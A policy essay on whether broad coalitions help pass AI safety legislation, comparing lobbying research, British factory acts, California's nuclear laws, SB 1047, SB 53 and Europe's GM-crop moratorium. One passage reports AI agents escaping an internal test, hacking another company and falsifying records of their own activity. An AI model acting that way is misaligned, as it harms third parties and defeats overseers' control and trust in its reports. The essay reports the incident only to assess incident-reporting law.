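California has a more complete record than Congress of which organizations support or oppose each bill. Legislative staff write analyses of every bill and list the organizations that sent formal letters for or against it. More than 250,000 of these analyses, written between 1997 and 2018, cover 33,176 bills. A bill counts as a success only if it passes both chambers, which is a stricter measure than Lorenz's.

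We can score the diversity of a bill's supporters as 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is the share of supporting groups that belong to type *i*, such as business or labor. If all the groups are one type, the score is 0. If they are evenly divided among four types, it is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. The score approaches 1 as the groups are spread more evenly across more types.

An increase of one point in the diversity of a bill's supporters, roughly the whole scale, went with 20–25% higher odds of passage. The odds are the chance that a bill passes divided by the chance that it fails. For a bill with a 50% chance, going from one type of supporter to an even mix of four would raise the chance to only 53% or 54%. Each additional supporter went with 1–3% higher odds, so ten more would raise the same bill's chance to between 52% and 57%.

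These gains are much smaller than in the earlier example, where a broad coalition doubled the chance of an AI law from 30% to 60%. At California's rates, the same change in diversity would raise 30% to about 34%. The example valued a strong rule at 10 and the fallback at 2. With a 34% chance of passage, the broad coalition would do better than the narrow campaign only if the rule were still worth at least about 9 after bargaining, so safety advocates could give up very little in exchange for partners. However, the California figures are averages over thousands of bills, most of them probably far less salient than AI legislation is now, and the benefit could be larger on a salient bill.

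A bill also gained less from additional supporters if its coalition was already diverse, and the drop was steeper if the coalition included groups representing racial minorities. This extra drop largely disappeared among the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often been on the same side before. Within that quarter, bills with more diverse supporters were more likely to pass, but bills with more supporters apparently were not. Legislators may find it easier to interpret support from groups they have often seen together.

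Two bills on police conduct from the 2019–2020 session fit this explanation. The one that failed had 66 supporting organizations of six types, while the one that passed had more than 200 of eight types. In the winning coalition, a major union and an Asian American civil rights group had taken the same side 27 times before. The same civil rights group and a different union, both in the losing coalition, had taken the same side only 13 times. This is thin evidence, but the broader pattern is a concern for AI campaigners because few of the organizations in the Pro-Human coalition are likely to have a long record of lobbying together. Some groups in AI politics began to build such a record during the successful 2025 campaign against federal preemption.

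### Why groups' choices make the evidence hard to read

These studies are all observational. Groups choose which bills to support and whom to join, for reasons that can affect a bill's chances in other ways. Some coalitions choose winnable issues, and some groups endorse a bill only after it looks likely to pass. Either would make diverse support look more useful than it is.

Other choices may have the opposite effect, making coalitions look less effective than they are. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (2025), reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. In the studies they examined most closely, six of seven tests supported the idea that features such as high salience or conflict encourage groups to form coalitions, and eleven of twelve supported the idea that weaker groups are more likely to form them. Coalitions may therefore have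 harder fights and weaker members than groups that lobby alone, but nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

Pritoni and colleagues describe the findings on whether coalitions increase influence as contradictory. Researchers also define "coalition" differently. Of the 80 articles, 59 required members to coordinate their activity, 12 counted everyone on the same side, and 6 required a formal organization. The California letters show which groups took the same side, even if they never spoke to each other, whereas Dwidar's groups signed the same document. The California results are therefore more relevant to a safety group that can get a union to write a separate letter but not to sign a joint one.

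### Diversity, compromise and bad news

*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which more diverse partners only sometimes agree on a more moderate proposal. Two groups want different versions of a policy, and a policymaker cares only whether the policy is good. Each group can pay to investigate a proposal and then decide whether to reveal what it finds. If the groups form a coalition, they must support the same proposal.

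Suppose the policymaker has a strong alternative and will give it up only if both groups present favorable findings. The groups then combine their evidence. If their aims are close, the group that proposes the coalition can ask for exactly what it wants. If their aims are further apart, it has to moderate the proposal to keep its partner. If they are too far apart, no proposal is worth the effort to both groups, and they do not lobby.

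If the alternative is weak, one favorable finding can be enough, and adding a more distant ally can make a coalition's proposal either more or less moderate. Groups with similar aims lobby separately. As their aims diverge, they form a coalition, and at first its proposal becomes less moderate because the partner increasingly dislikes what might happen if the two compete, so it will accept worse terms. If their aims diverge further, the proposal becomes more moderate again, because the partner will not pay for an investigation unless it likes the policy enough.

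A coalition of this kind can also hide bad news. One group investigates, and if it finds nothing favorable, the other tries. They reveal only a success, so the policymaker cannot tell whether they hid a failure or never looked. In Dodyk's example, a proposal starts with a 25% chance of being good, and one favorable finding raises this to 60%. If the policymaker knows that two groups may have looked and that at least one found something favorable, the chance is only about 51%. Competing groups have to reveal more, so when groups cooperate, a weak alternative can leave the policymaker worse off.

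The model is very simple, with two groups and a policymaker who doesn't care which of them benefits. Dodyk did not test it on real coalitions, but it gives a reason to doubt that agreement among diverse groups always shows that a policy is good. For example, if a safety group and a publisher both endorse a method of testing AI models, they may both have kept quiet about evidence that the method misses dangerous abilities.

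### Getting what the coalition asked for

Success in these studies means that a coalition got its preferred policy, an agency adopted its wording, or a bill moved forward. None of these outcomes necessarily reduces a hazard. Dwidar's software would record influence if an agency copied a coalition's text for a reporting form, even if nobody read the form. Lorenz's measure would count a bill as a success if a committee amended it and the full chamber then ignored it.

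Weakening its demands can even make a coalition look more successful. If safety advocates ask for voluntary testing instead of mandatory testing to satisfy their partners, they are more likely to get what they ask for. Researchers studying lobbying would count that as a win, although mandatory testing would have reduced the danger more. These studies did not compare the strength of the resulting laws, so they cannot show whether broader coalitions improve safety.

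### Which side of the divide frontier AI is on

Federal AI legislation as a whole is now probably salient by Junk's definition, because AI companies and a wide range of other groups are trying to shape it. Her results therefore suggest that a diverse coalition would help in lobbying on it, and so do Lorenz's.

But Junk measured salience issue by issue, and a single bill can contain several issues. Many groups care whether Congress overrides state laws, but far fewer are likely to lobby over what an independent auditor must examine or whether a rule should begin at 10²⁶ operations. These details may largely determine how much a law reduces the danger, and they are probably low-salience issues, on which Junk found that uniform coalitions did better. Getting a publisher to agree on a computing threshold, for example, would take extra work and reassure few legislators.

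Safety advocates could therefore use a broad alliance to win time on the agenda and defend state laws, while a small group of specialists negotiated the technical text. The partners would have to trust the specialists not to trade away something they cared about. The specialists would also have less outside support when facing the AI companies' experts than they had in the public campaign.

If Congress passed a testing law, an agency would probably settle many of the remaining details after most lobbyists had moved on to other bills. Dwidar's results suggest that a union's signature on a joint comment could help at that stage, but Junk's suggest that it could hurt because the question would be so obscure.

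## When a broad alliance wins a specific rule

Specialists have written the technical text for broad alliances, but they usually worked for people who had resisted the alliance's main demand. This happened with the laws on British factories in 1833, nuclear plants in California in 1976 and AI in California in 2025. In each case, a sweeping demand failed and a more specific law passed.

### British factories

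The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Knitters around Nottingham objected to employers who made cheap, shoddy stockings on wide frames and hired untrained workers. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, cloth finishers and weavers feared that shearing frames and power looms would take their work. All of these workers were defending their trades and had few allies outside them. The government sent about 12,000 troops, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The Nottingham knitters had also promoted a bill against shoddy goods and abuses of pay, which the Commons passed in weakened form and the Lords rejected.

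The Ten Hours movement, which began in 1830, had a much wider membership than the Luddites and was much more successful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the Luddites were also violent and secretive, and Britain was at war with France for most of the time they were active.

Richard Oastler, the movement's best-known leader, was a Tory land agent who compared child labor in Yorkshire's mills with colonial slavery. John Wood, a Bradford mill owner with about 500 employees, had persuaded him to look into the children's working conditions. Mill workers, many of them radicals who wanted working men to have the vote, organized local Short Time Committees. Oastler opposed giving working men the vote, but in 1831 he and a group of Huddersfield workers agreed to campaign together and set aside party and religion, much as Stix and Maas recommend.

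The alliance's members had different reasons for wanting a shorter day. Clergymen such as George Bull of Bradford worried about exhausted children who got no schooling, and some Tory landowners disliked the new manufacturers. Adult workers wanted to go home earlier, but most members of Parliament thought the law should not interfere with a grown man's hours. The movement therefore asked for a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18. Spinners needed children to mend broken threads, so a mill that sent its children home after ten hours would probably have to stop for the day.

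Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, introduced a ten-hours bill and chaired a committee that took harrowing evidence from mill workers in 1832. He then lost his seat, and Lord Ashley took over the bill. Manufacturers complained that the committee had heard only one side, and in April 1833 the Commons voted by 74 to 73 for a new inquiry by royal commissioners. The commissioners agreed that children needed protection but accused the campaigners of using the children to shorten adults' working day. They recommended a very short working day for young children, who could work in two shifts so that the mill and its adult workers could keep working. In July the Commons rejected Ashley's ten-hour clause by 238 to 93, and the government passed its own version.

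| | Ashley's bill | The 1833 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 9 | No mill work | No mill work, except in silk |
| Ages 9 to 12 | 10 hours a day | 9 hours a day, 48 a week, plus schooling |
| Ages 13 to 17 | 10 hours a day | 12 hours a day, 69 a week |
| Enforcement | Local magistrates | Four salaried inspectors with a right to enter mills |

The minimum age had applied to cotton mills since 1819, and both sides wanted to extend it. Parliament refused the movement's own demand, a ten-hour limit for teenagers. The stricter limit for young children, the schooling and the inspectors came from the government's counterproposal.

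The inspectors mattered most. Parliament had passed factory laws since 1802, mostly at the urging of a few reforming employers and politicians, but local magistrates hardly enforced them. Those laws are a rough guide to what a narrow campaign could achieve, and the 1833 Act was clearly better. The Ten Hours campaigners saw it as a defeat, but they probably deserve some credit for the Act, because the government had no factory bill of its own until Ashley's bill looked likely to pass.

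The law that most resembles a modern safety rule came in 1844. Leonard Horner and the other inspectors had spent years reporting on accidents in which turning shafts caught workers' hair or clothes. The 1844 Act made mill owners fence flywheels, hoists and the shafts and gears that carried power through the mill. It also banned letting children or teenagers clean that gearing while it was moving. If a machine injured a worker, the home secretary could authorize an inspector to sue for damages on the worker's behalf. The rule was specific because the inspectors had seen which machines hurt people. Fencing was never the movement's main demand, but without the movement there might have been no inspectors to propose it.

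The 1844 Act also limited women to twelve hours a day, and it allowed children to start work at age eight if they worked only half a day. Ashley again sought a ten-hour limit. On one night in March, the Commons rejected a twelve-hour limit by three votes and a ten-hour limit by seven. Prime Minister Robert Peel then made clear that he would resign if he lost, and he won the vote.

The movement won its ten-hour limit in 1847, through a bill from John Fielden, a radical MP who owned cotton mills. By then Peel had lost office after repealing the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Many Tory landowners blamed the manufacturers for the repeal and were happy to vote against them. A recession had also put many mills on short hours, which weakened the argument that a ten-hour limit would ruin them. The Act limited women and people aged 13 to 17 to ten hours a day from May 1848. Some employers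 responded by staggering these workers' shifts so that the men could keep working, and in 1850 the judges allowed it. Parliament closed this loophole later that year by fixing the times between which women and teenagers could work, but it added half an hour to their day in return.

The alliance therefore needed seventeen years, a split in the governing party and a recession to win its members' shared demand. The more precise rules came earlier and met less resistance because they did not threaten to shorten men's working day.

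### California's nuclear laws

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15. It would have blocked new nuclear plants and gradually cut the output of existing ones unless companies accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of each house of the legislature agreed that safety systems and waste storage worked. Its supporters included environmentalists, people who lived near planned reactors, Ralph Nader, and the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual group from the Palo Alto area whose members saw nuclear power as a moral question. Three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division that February and campaigned for the measure. Utilities, reactor manufacturers and construction unions opposed it, and it lost by about two to one.

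By then the state had already passed narrower laws. An Assembly committee under Charles Warren had held long hearings on the initiative and drafted alternatives, and Governor Jerry Brown signed three bills a few days before the vote. The most important barred the state's energy commission from approving a new plant until the commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already under construction could go ahead.

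The new laws addressed one defined problem, and a state agency could decide whether anyone had solved it. Proposition 15 would have left that decision to a two-thirds vote, which a minority could block indefinitely. The laws also gave worried voters a milder alternative. Some probably rejected the initiative because they thought the legislature had dealt with the matter, although the size of the defeat suggests it would have lost anyway. The initiative's supporters still helped produce the laws, since their campaign led the committee to begin its hearings. This is a positive *radical flank effect*, in which a movement's more extreme demands make moderate ones easier to accept.

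Two utilities sued, arguing that California's waste law was really a safety law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, while states kept their usual powers over the cost of electricity and the need for new plants. The utilities had a reasonable case, because legislators had written the waste law in response to an initiative about safety.

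In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the waste law. Justice Byron White accepted California's argument that the law's purpose was economic. If used fuel had nowhere to go, a plant's storage might fill up. The plant might then face unpredictable costs or have to close, leaving customers to pay for a power station that produced no power. White wrote that a halt based on safety concerns would have fallen within a field Congress had reserved for the federal government. But he declined to look for California's true motive, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should be free to refuse new reactors even out of fear of accidents.

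The coalition's mixed motives therefore helped in court. California would have had a much weaker defense if campaigners had talked only about radiation and not also about electricity bills. If Congress reserved regulation of catastrophic AI risk for itself, a state might similarly be able to defend a law that protects workers or consumers, depending on the wording of the federal law.

The condition has never been met. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national waste site in 1987, but the federal government later abandoned the project and has opened no other permanent site. California has approved no new nuclear plant since 1976. In 1978 it rejected Sundesert, a plant planned for the desert near Blythe, after the developers had spent about $100 million. State legislators have repeatedly proposed exemptions for newer types of reactor, but none had become law by the end of 2025.

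The waste law's specific condition has therefore worked as a moratorium for half a century. This gave people who wanted no more reactors most of what the voters had refused them, but it did much less for people who wanted safer reactors, because the law did nothing about the risk of an accident at plants already running or under construction. One of these, Diablo Canyon, still operates, and the legislature voted in 2022 to keep it open until 2030. The law's effect is hard to isolate, because rising costs and slower growth in demand led utilities across the country to cancel reactors, including in states with no such law.

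### SB 1047

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes developers' duties under the June version of the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

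SB 1047's supporters were as varied as those of the later Pro-Human declaration. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, and unions of service, food and iron workers. Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance.

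The performers in this alliance backed SB 1047 after they had already won protections for themselves. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves. A week later, more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers wrote to ask him to sign SB 1047 as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), they thanked him for protecting artists and called SB 1047 a bill "about protecting everyone." A partner can evidently keep helping after it gets its own law. But a letter takes little effort, and Newsom had less to fear from performers whose own bills he had just signed.

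The opponents were varied too. CalMatters (2024) named Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill, an unusual step for state legislation. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate 30 to 9 on August 29.

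Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a law based on more evidence, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He then appointed three people to lead an expert group on frontier AI: Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

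### SB 53

The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks, that governments be able to check what companies tell them, and that developers report serious incidents. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53, a smaller bill he already had in progress, around these recommendations, and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) covers the main differences from SB 1047.

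| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of those models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must provide for reasonable safeguards | Must be published and followed, but the developer sets the standard |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
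| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing would have been $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times the limit under SB 53. Both bills protected whistleblowers, but SB 53 covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents. The final amendments removed protection for contractors.

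Those amendments, made in early September 2025 to answer opponents' concerns, weakened the bill considerably. Wiener dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, although the expert group had stressed independent evaluation. He cut the highest fine from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. He also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

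The supporters stayed after the changes. The committee's list has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. Among them are three unions, several parents' and children's groups, privacy campaigners, many AI safety organizations and Anthropic. The list includes the state labor federation but not SAG-AFTRA. The committee pointed out that some groups may not have had time to react. A union or a parents' group also had little reason to withdraw over an audit that was five years away, so Wiener lost few allies by removing it.

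Anthropic argued that SB 53 would legally require what the company and several competitors already did voluntarily. It warned that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. If so, the bill's main benefit is to prevent existing practice from getting worse.

Nine business groups opposed SB 53 or asked for further changes. The state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations objected to fines for paperwork errors, special whistleblower rules for a single industry, and the risk of leaking trade secrets. They also complained that the bill ignored small companies with dangerous models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for the same reason. According to Winshell, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

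### What the AI laws have done so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet without permission and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, and some falsified records of their own activity. Mission Local reported that an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told legislators the episode didn't meet the law's threshold. The public learned about it from OpenAI and from outside investigators, whom OpenAI allowed to examine only 18 days of activity.

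One of the late amendments may be to blame. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack apparently injured nobody. Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The June 2024 version fits it better, because that version covered critical failures of a developer's controls and models that act autonomously without a user's request. But it also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed.

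New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

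Illinois has since enacted a third law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A specific rule that passes in one state can therefore become a model for others, along with its weaknesses. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. (Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group, is among the report's writers.)

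California has begun to add some of what it left out. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws on AI auditing that Newsom signed in September 2026. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other will make AI auditors register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory outside verification, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. These measures resemble parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. All the state laws remain exposed to federal attempts to override them.

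### Breadth, narrower content or an earlier defeat

SB 1047 and SB 53 both had broad support, so breadth explains little of the difference in their outcomes. Support was probably broader in 2024, when the performers took part, and the Senate's votes on the two bills were almost the same. The opposition changed more. SB 1047's opponents included AI companies, investors, members of Congress and a famous scientist, while the opponents registered against SB 53 were all business groups. Lorenz's net diversity score would therefore be higher for SB 53, even if its alliance was somewhat smaller.

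Narrower content is a better explanation, though Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't support it very well. He had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed a bill that used the same computing threshold and put most of its duties on the richest companies. The lighter duties probably mattered more to him than which models the bill covered. Similarly, Parliament accepted a very strict limit on young children's working hours in 1833 because it did not limit adults' hours.

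The defeat of SB 1047 also helped, since it led to the expert group and made a second veto awkward for a governor who had promised to act. But a defeat isn't necessary, because California passed its nuclear laws before Proposition 15 lost, and the British government wrote its factory bill while Ashley's was still before Parliament. In both cases, officials offered a narrower law in response to a sweeping measure that could still pass. A defeated bill can have the same effect if its supporters are likely to try again, as SB 1047's were.

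The best explanation is that the sweeping demand made inaction risky for politicians, and the narrower text gave them something they could accept. The alliance's breadth probably mattered most at the start, when it helped the demand get far enough to be a threat. All three cases ended in a law, so we can't tell from them how often this works.

In each case, an official inquiry also shaped the text of the rule. The alliance's leaders had limited control over the royal commission, the Assembly committee or Newsom's expert group, so safety advocates may gain more from a seat on such a body than from another partner in the campaign. Two of the inquiries included people who distrusted the original demand, yet the royal commissioners proposed the inspectors that the campaigners had not asked for.

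The inspectors also help explain why the 1833 Act improved over time. They could walk into a mill, see an unfenced shaft and report it to the home secretary, who eventually asked Parliament for a fencing rule. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly has to rely on what AI companies send it. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The recommendations Newsom ordered the following month were also to cover auditors working inside the companies, who could find and report problems as the mill inspectors did.

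## When the result is a moratorium

California's nuclear waste law became a moratorium because nobody met its condition. European governments deliberately stopped approving genetically modified crops, under pressure from a more varied alliance. Their case shows what happens when an alliance's members want a halt to end for different reasons.

### Why a halt attracts mixed coalitions

Every member of a coalition can gain something immediately from a halt, whatever their complaint. Holly Elmore, the director of Pause AI's US organization, made this case in a 2024 WIRED report, reposted on Slashdot as *How Do You Protest AI Development?* She wanted the movement to be a "broad church" that included artists and copyright owners. She argued that campaigners for a pause didn't have to decide which harm mattered most, because only a pause addressed all of them.

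Coalition members also avoid an argument about standards when they seek a halt. They only need to define the activity that must stop, while a testing rule for AI models would require them to decide which abilities are dangerous, how to measure them and what counts as a pass.

The groups argue about standards again when they discuss how the moratorium should end, because each has its own condition for ending it, as in the invented example with four groups. A campaign can postpone this disagreement while it has no power.

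Some people will only join a protest if its demand is precise. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he joined a march in San Francisco that July because of its exact demand, and would have stayed away from one based on a general dislike of AI. The organizers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the other major developers credibly did the same. *You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation to another protest for a conditional pause, expected a more mixed crowd, including people worried about data centers' water use and about child suicide. It told safety advocates that the demand itself was about catastrophe, concentrated power and the loss of human labor's value. A demand for a precise halt can evidently attract a mixed crowd too, though neither account shows how many of the marchers shared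 the organizers' reasons.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

From 1990, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the European Union needed permission under Directive 90/220. The company carried out its own safety studies and applied to one member state. If that government approved and no other objected, the company could sell the crop across the EU. If another government objected, a committee of national officials voted on the application, and ministers voted if the officials could not settle it. Approval required a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. If the ministers reached no decision, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the crop.

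*Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) describes how this system broke down. The EU approved a herbicide-tolerant soybean in 1996, and then an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, over objections from Austria, Britain, Sweden and Denmark. The directive did not require labels. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy promptly banned the maize, using a clause meant for newly discovered dangers. In April 1997 the EU's scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but the ministers refused to overturn them.

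The EU passed a labeling law for new foods in 1997. It exempted the GM soybean and GM maize that people were arguing about, and left each government to decide how to test food and what the labels should contain. By 1998 the EU had approved 16 GM products, and another 11 were awaiting approval.

At a meeting of environment ministers in Luxembourg in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg signed a declaration that they would block new authorizations of GM products until the EU had rules for labeling them and tracing them through the food supply, as edie's *EU* reported. The text, in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), also called for risk assessments suited to European ecosystems and mentioned the need to restore public and market confidence. It did not mention patents or small farms.

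These five governments had enough votes to block any approval. They held 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and a qualified majority required 62. Even if all ten other governments had voted for a crop, it would have received only 57.

The ministers never formally adopted a moratorium. Their lawyers had advised that they could not suspend the existing directive, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a "de facto moratorium" and admitted that legally they could not use the name, Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported. The Commission opposed a general suspension and wanted to tighten the directive instead, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999). The Commission could still have approved crops whenever the ministers deadlocked, but for almost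 five years it chose not to. Despite the halt, the EU let in six products for food use between late 1999 and 2002, mostly made from oilseed rape and cotton.

Europe's campaigners therefore didn't need a new law. Nobody could sell a GM crop without permission, so the fallback was already a ban, and a minority of governments could keep it in place by withholding approval.

The EU then wrote the stricter rules. A 2001 directive required a fuller assessment of each crop, including delayed effects on health and the environment. Two regulations in 2003 made companies trace GM ingredients from the farm to the shop and label food and animal feed made from GM crops, even if no modified DNA remained. A new scientific body, the European Food Safety Authority, would assess applications. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweet corn.

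The halt probably contributed more to the 2003 rules than to the 2001 directive. The directive was already in progress, since ministers at the same Luxembourg meeting in June 1999 agreed on a draft that strengthened risk assessment and monitoring. The 2003 rules covered labeling and tracing, which the five governments had set as conditions for ending the halt. A moratorium with a stated end condition can evidently produce a targeted rule, and in this case it took about four years.

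### Why the new rules did not end the dispute

The governments soon deadlocked again. Tiberghien and Papic counted 18 votes on approvals between December 2003 and spring 2006, in the committee and among ministers, and none produced a qualified majority for or against. In 15 of them, governments with more than half the votes either opposed the crop or abstained. The Commission kept approving crops on its own.

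Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands had objected to the lack of labels in the 1990s, and they began voting for approvals once the EU required labels. Most of the other opponents kept voting against approvals, as did many of the countries that joined the EU in 2004. The new rules had addressed only some of the movement's complaints.

| Complaint | What the rules of 2001 and 2003 did |
| --- | --- |
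| GM crops might harm health or wildlife | Required fuller assessment and monitoring |
| Shoppers can't tell what they are eating | Required labels and tracing |
| GM pollen reaches organic and ordinary fields | Left this to national governments |
| Companies own seeds through patents | Nothing |
| Industrial farming squeezes out smallholders | Nothing |
| Trade rules override local choices | Nothing |
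| Officials approve crops without majority support | Let the Commission keep doing so |

Campaigners such as the Confédération Paysanne had spent years linking these complaints, so answering two of them did not end the campaign.

The law let a government refuse an approved crop only on grounds of risk, so people with other objections had to present them as concerns about risk. This damaged trust in the scientists. Governments and campaigners accused the Food Safety Authority of favoring the industry, and in April 2006 the EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said the Authority could not give a sound opinion on long-term effects. The Commission responded by proposing better scientific procedures. Tiberghien and Papic doubted that this would help if the disagreement was political.

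The rules on keeping GM crops away from other fields give some support to their doubt. Each country set its own minimum distance, supposedly on scientific grounds. For maize it was 25 meters in the Netherlands and 800 in Luxembourg. For beets the range was wider, from 1.5 meters in the Netherlands to 2,000 in Luxembourg. Differences in landscape and farming are unlikely to explain all of this variation.

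Trade law made the problem worse. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in September 2006 its panel found that Europe had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO 2006). European officials had denied that any moratorium existed. The panel objected to undue delay in applying the EU's rules, not to the rules themselves, and found that several national bans lacked a proper scientific basis. Governments could therefore defend a restriction abroad only by pointing to a risk, although many of their voters had other reasons for wanting it.

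The ruling didn't open the market very far. The EU authorized 34 GM products between the start of the dispute and December 2010, but American officials were still complaining about delays (WTO 2010).

### Deadlock as a rival explanation

The breadth of the coalition may explain why the dispute lasted, but Tiberghien and Papic prefer the explanation that EU institutions were so divided that outsiders could keep exploiting the deadlock. The Commission's departments disagreed with each other, the European Parliament was more sympathetic to environmentalists than the Commission, and ministers could not reach a majority. Each public failure to agree made the final approvals look less legitimate and gave opponents another opportunity.

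They reject several simpler explanations. Protectionism is a poor explanation because Europe had a strong biotechnology industry, and the biggest farming organizations mostly supported GM crops. Culture is also a poor explanation, since France was the EU's most pro-GM government until about 1998 and led the opposition a year later. Fear after the outbreak of mad cow disease in British cattle may have helped campaigners in Britain. But the movements in Denmark, Austria and Germany began before that crisis, and Europeans later regained their trust in beef without changing their minds about GM food.

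One example of outsiders gaining influence is a network of regions that declared themselves GM-free. Ten regions founded it in November 2003, and by November 2005 it had 40. Some had conservative governments that wanted to protect a national identity, others had left-wing and green governments that opposed globalization, and a few in Spain already grew GM crops. They agreed that each region should have the right to choose whether to allow GM crops. Like the defense of state AI laws, this is a procedural demand about who gets to decide.

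A vote outside the EU also helped them. In November 2005, 55% of Swiss voters, with a majority in every canton, supported a five-year ban on growing GM crops, against the advice of their government, parliament and scientists. The Swiss campaign had deliberately brought together farmers who wanted to farm without GM crops and townspeople who wanted GM-free food. Austria cited the result when it called a European conference on the subject the following spring.

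Tiberghien and Papic contrast this with Japan. Until 2001 its government followed a similar path, adopting strict safety, environmental and labeling rules under public pressure. The debate then quieted, and Japan kept trading with the United States and Canada without serious disruption. If similar rules calmed the debate in one country but not the other, the rules alone can't explain the result.

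But Japan differed from Europe in two ways. It had one national government that could make a decision and keep to it, which supports their explanation. It also had a narrower movement. Consumer associations led the Japanese campaign, whereas in Europe farmers' unions and anti-globalization groups joined the environmentalists and turned GM crops into a symbol of global capitalism. Tiberghien and Papic themselves point out that no such enlargement took place in Japan. Labels answer a consumer's complaint fairly well, so they might have calmed the Japanese dispute even if Japan's institutions had been as divided as Europe's. (Japanese farmers have also grown almost no GM food crops, so the rules there mostly governed imports.)

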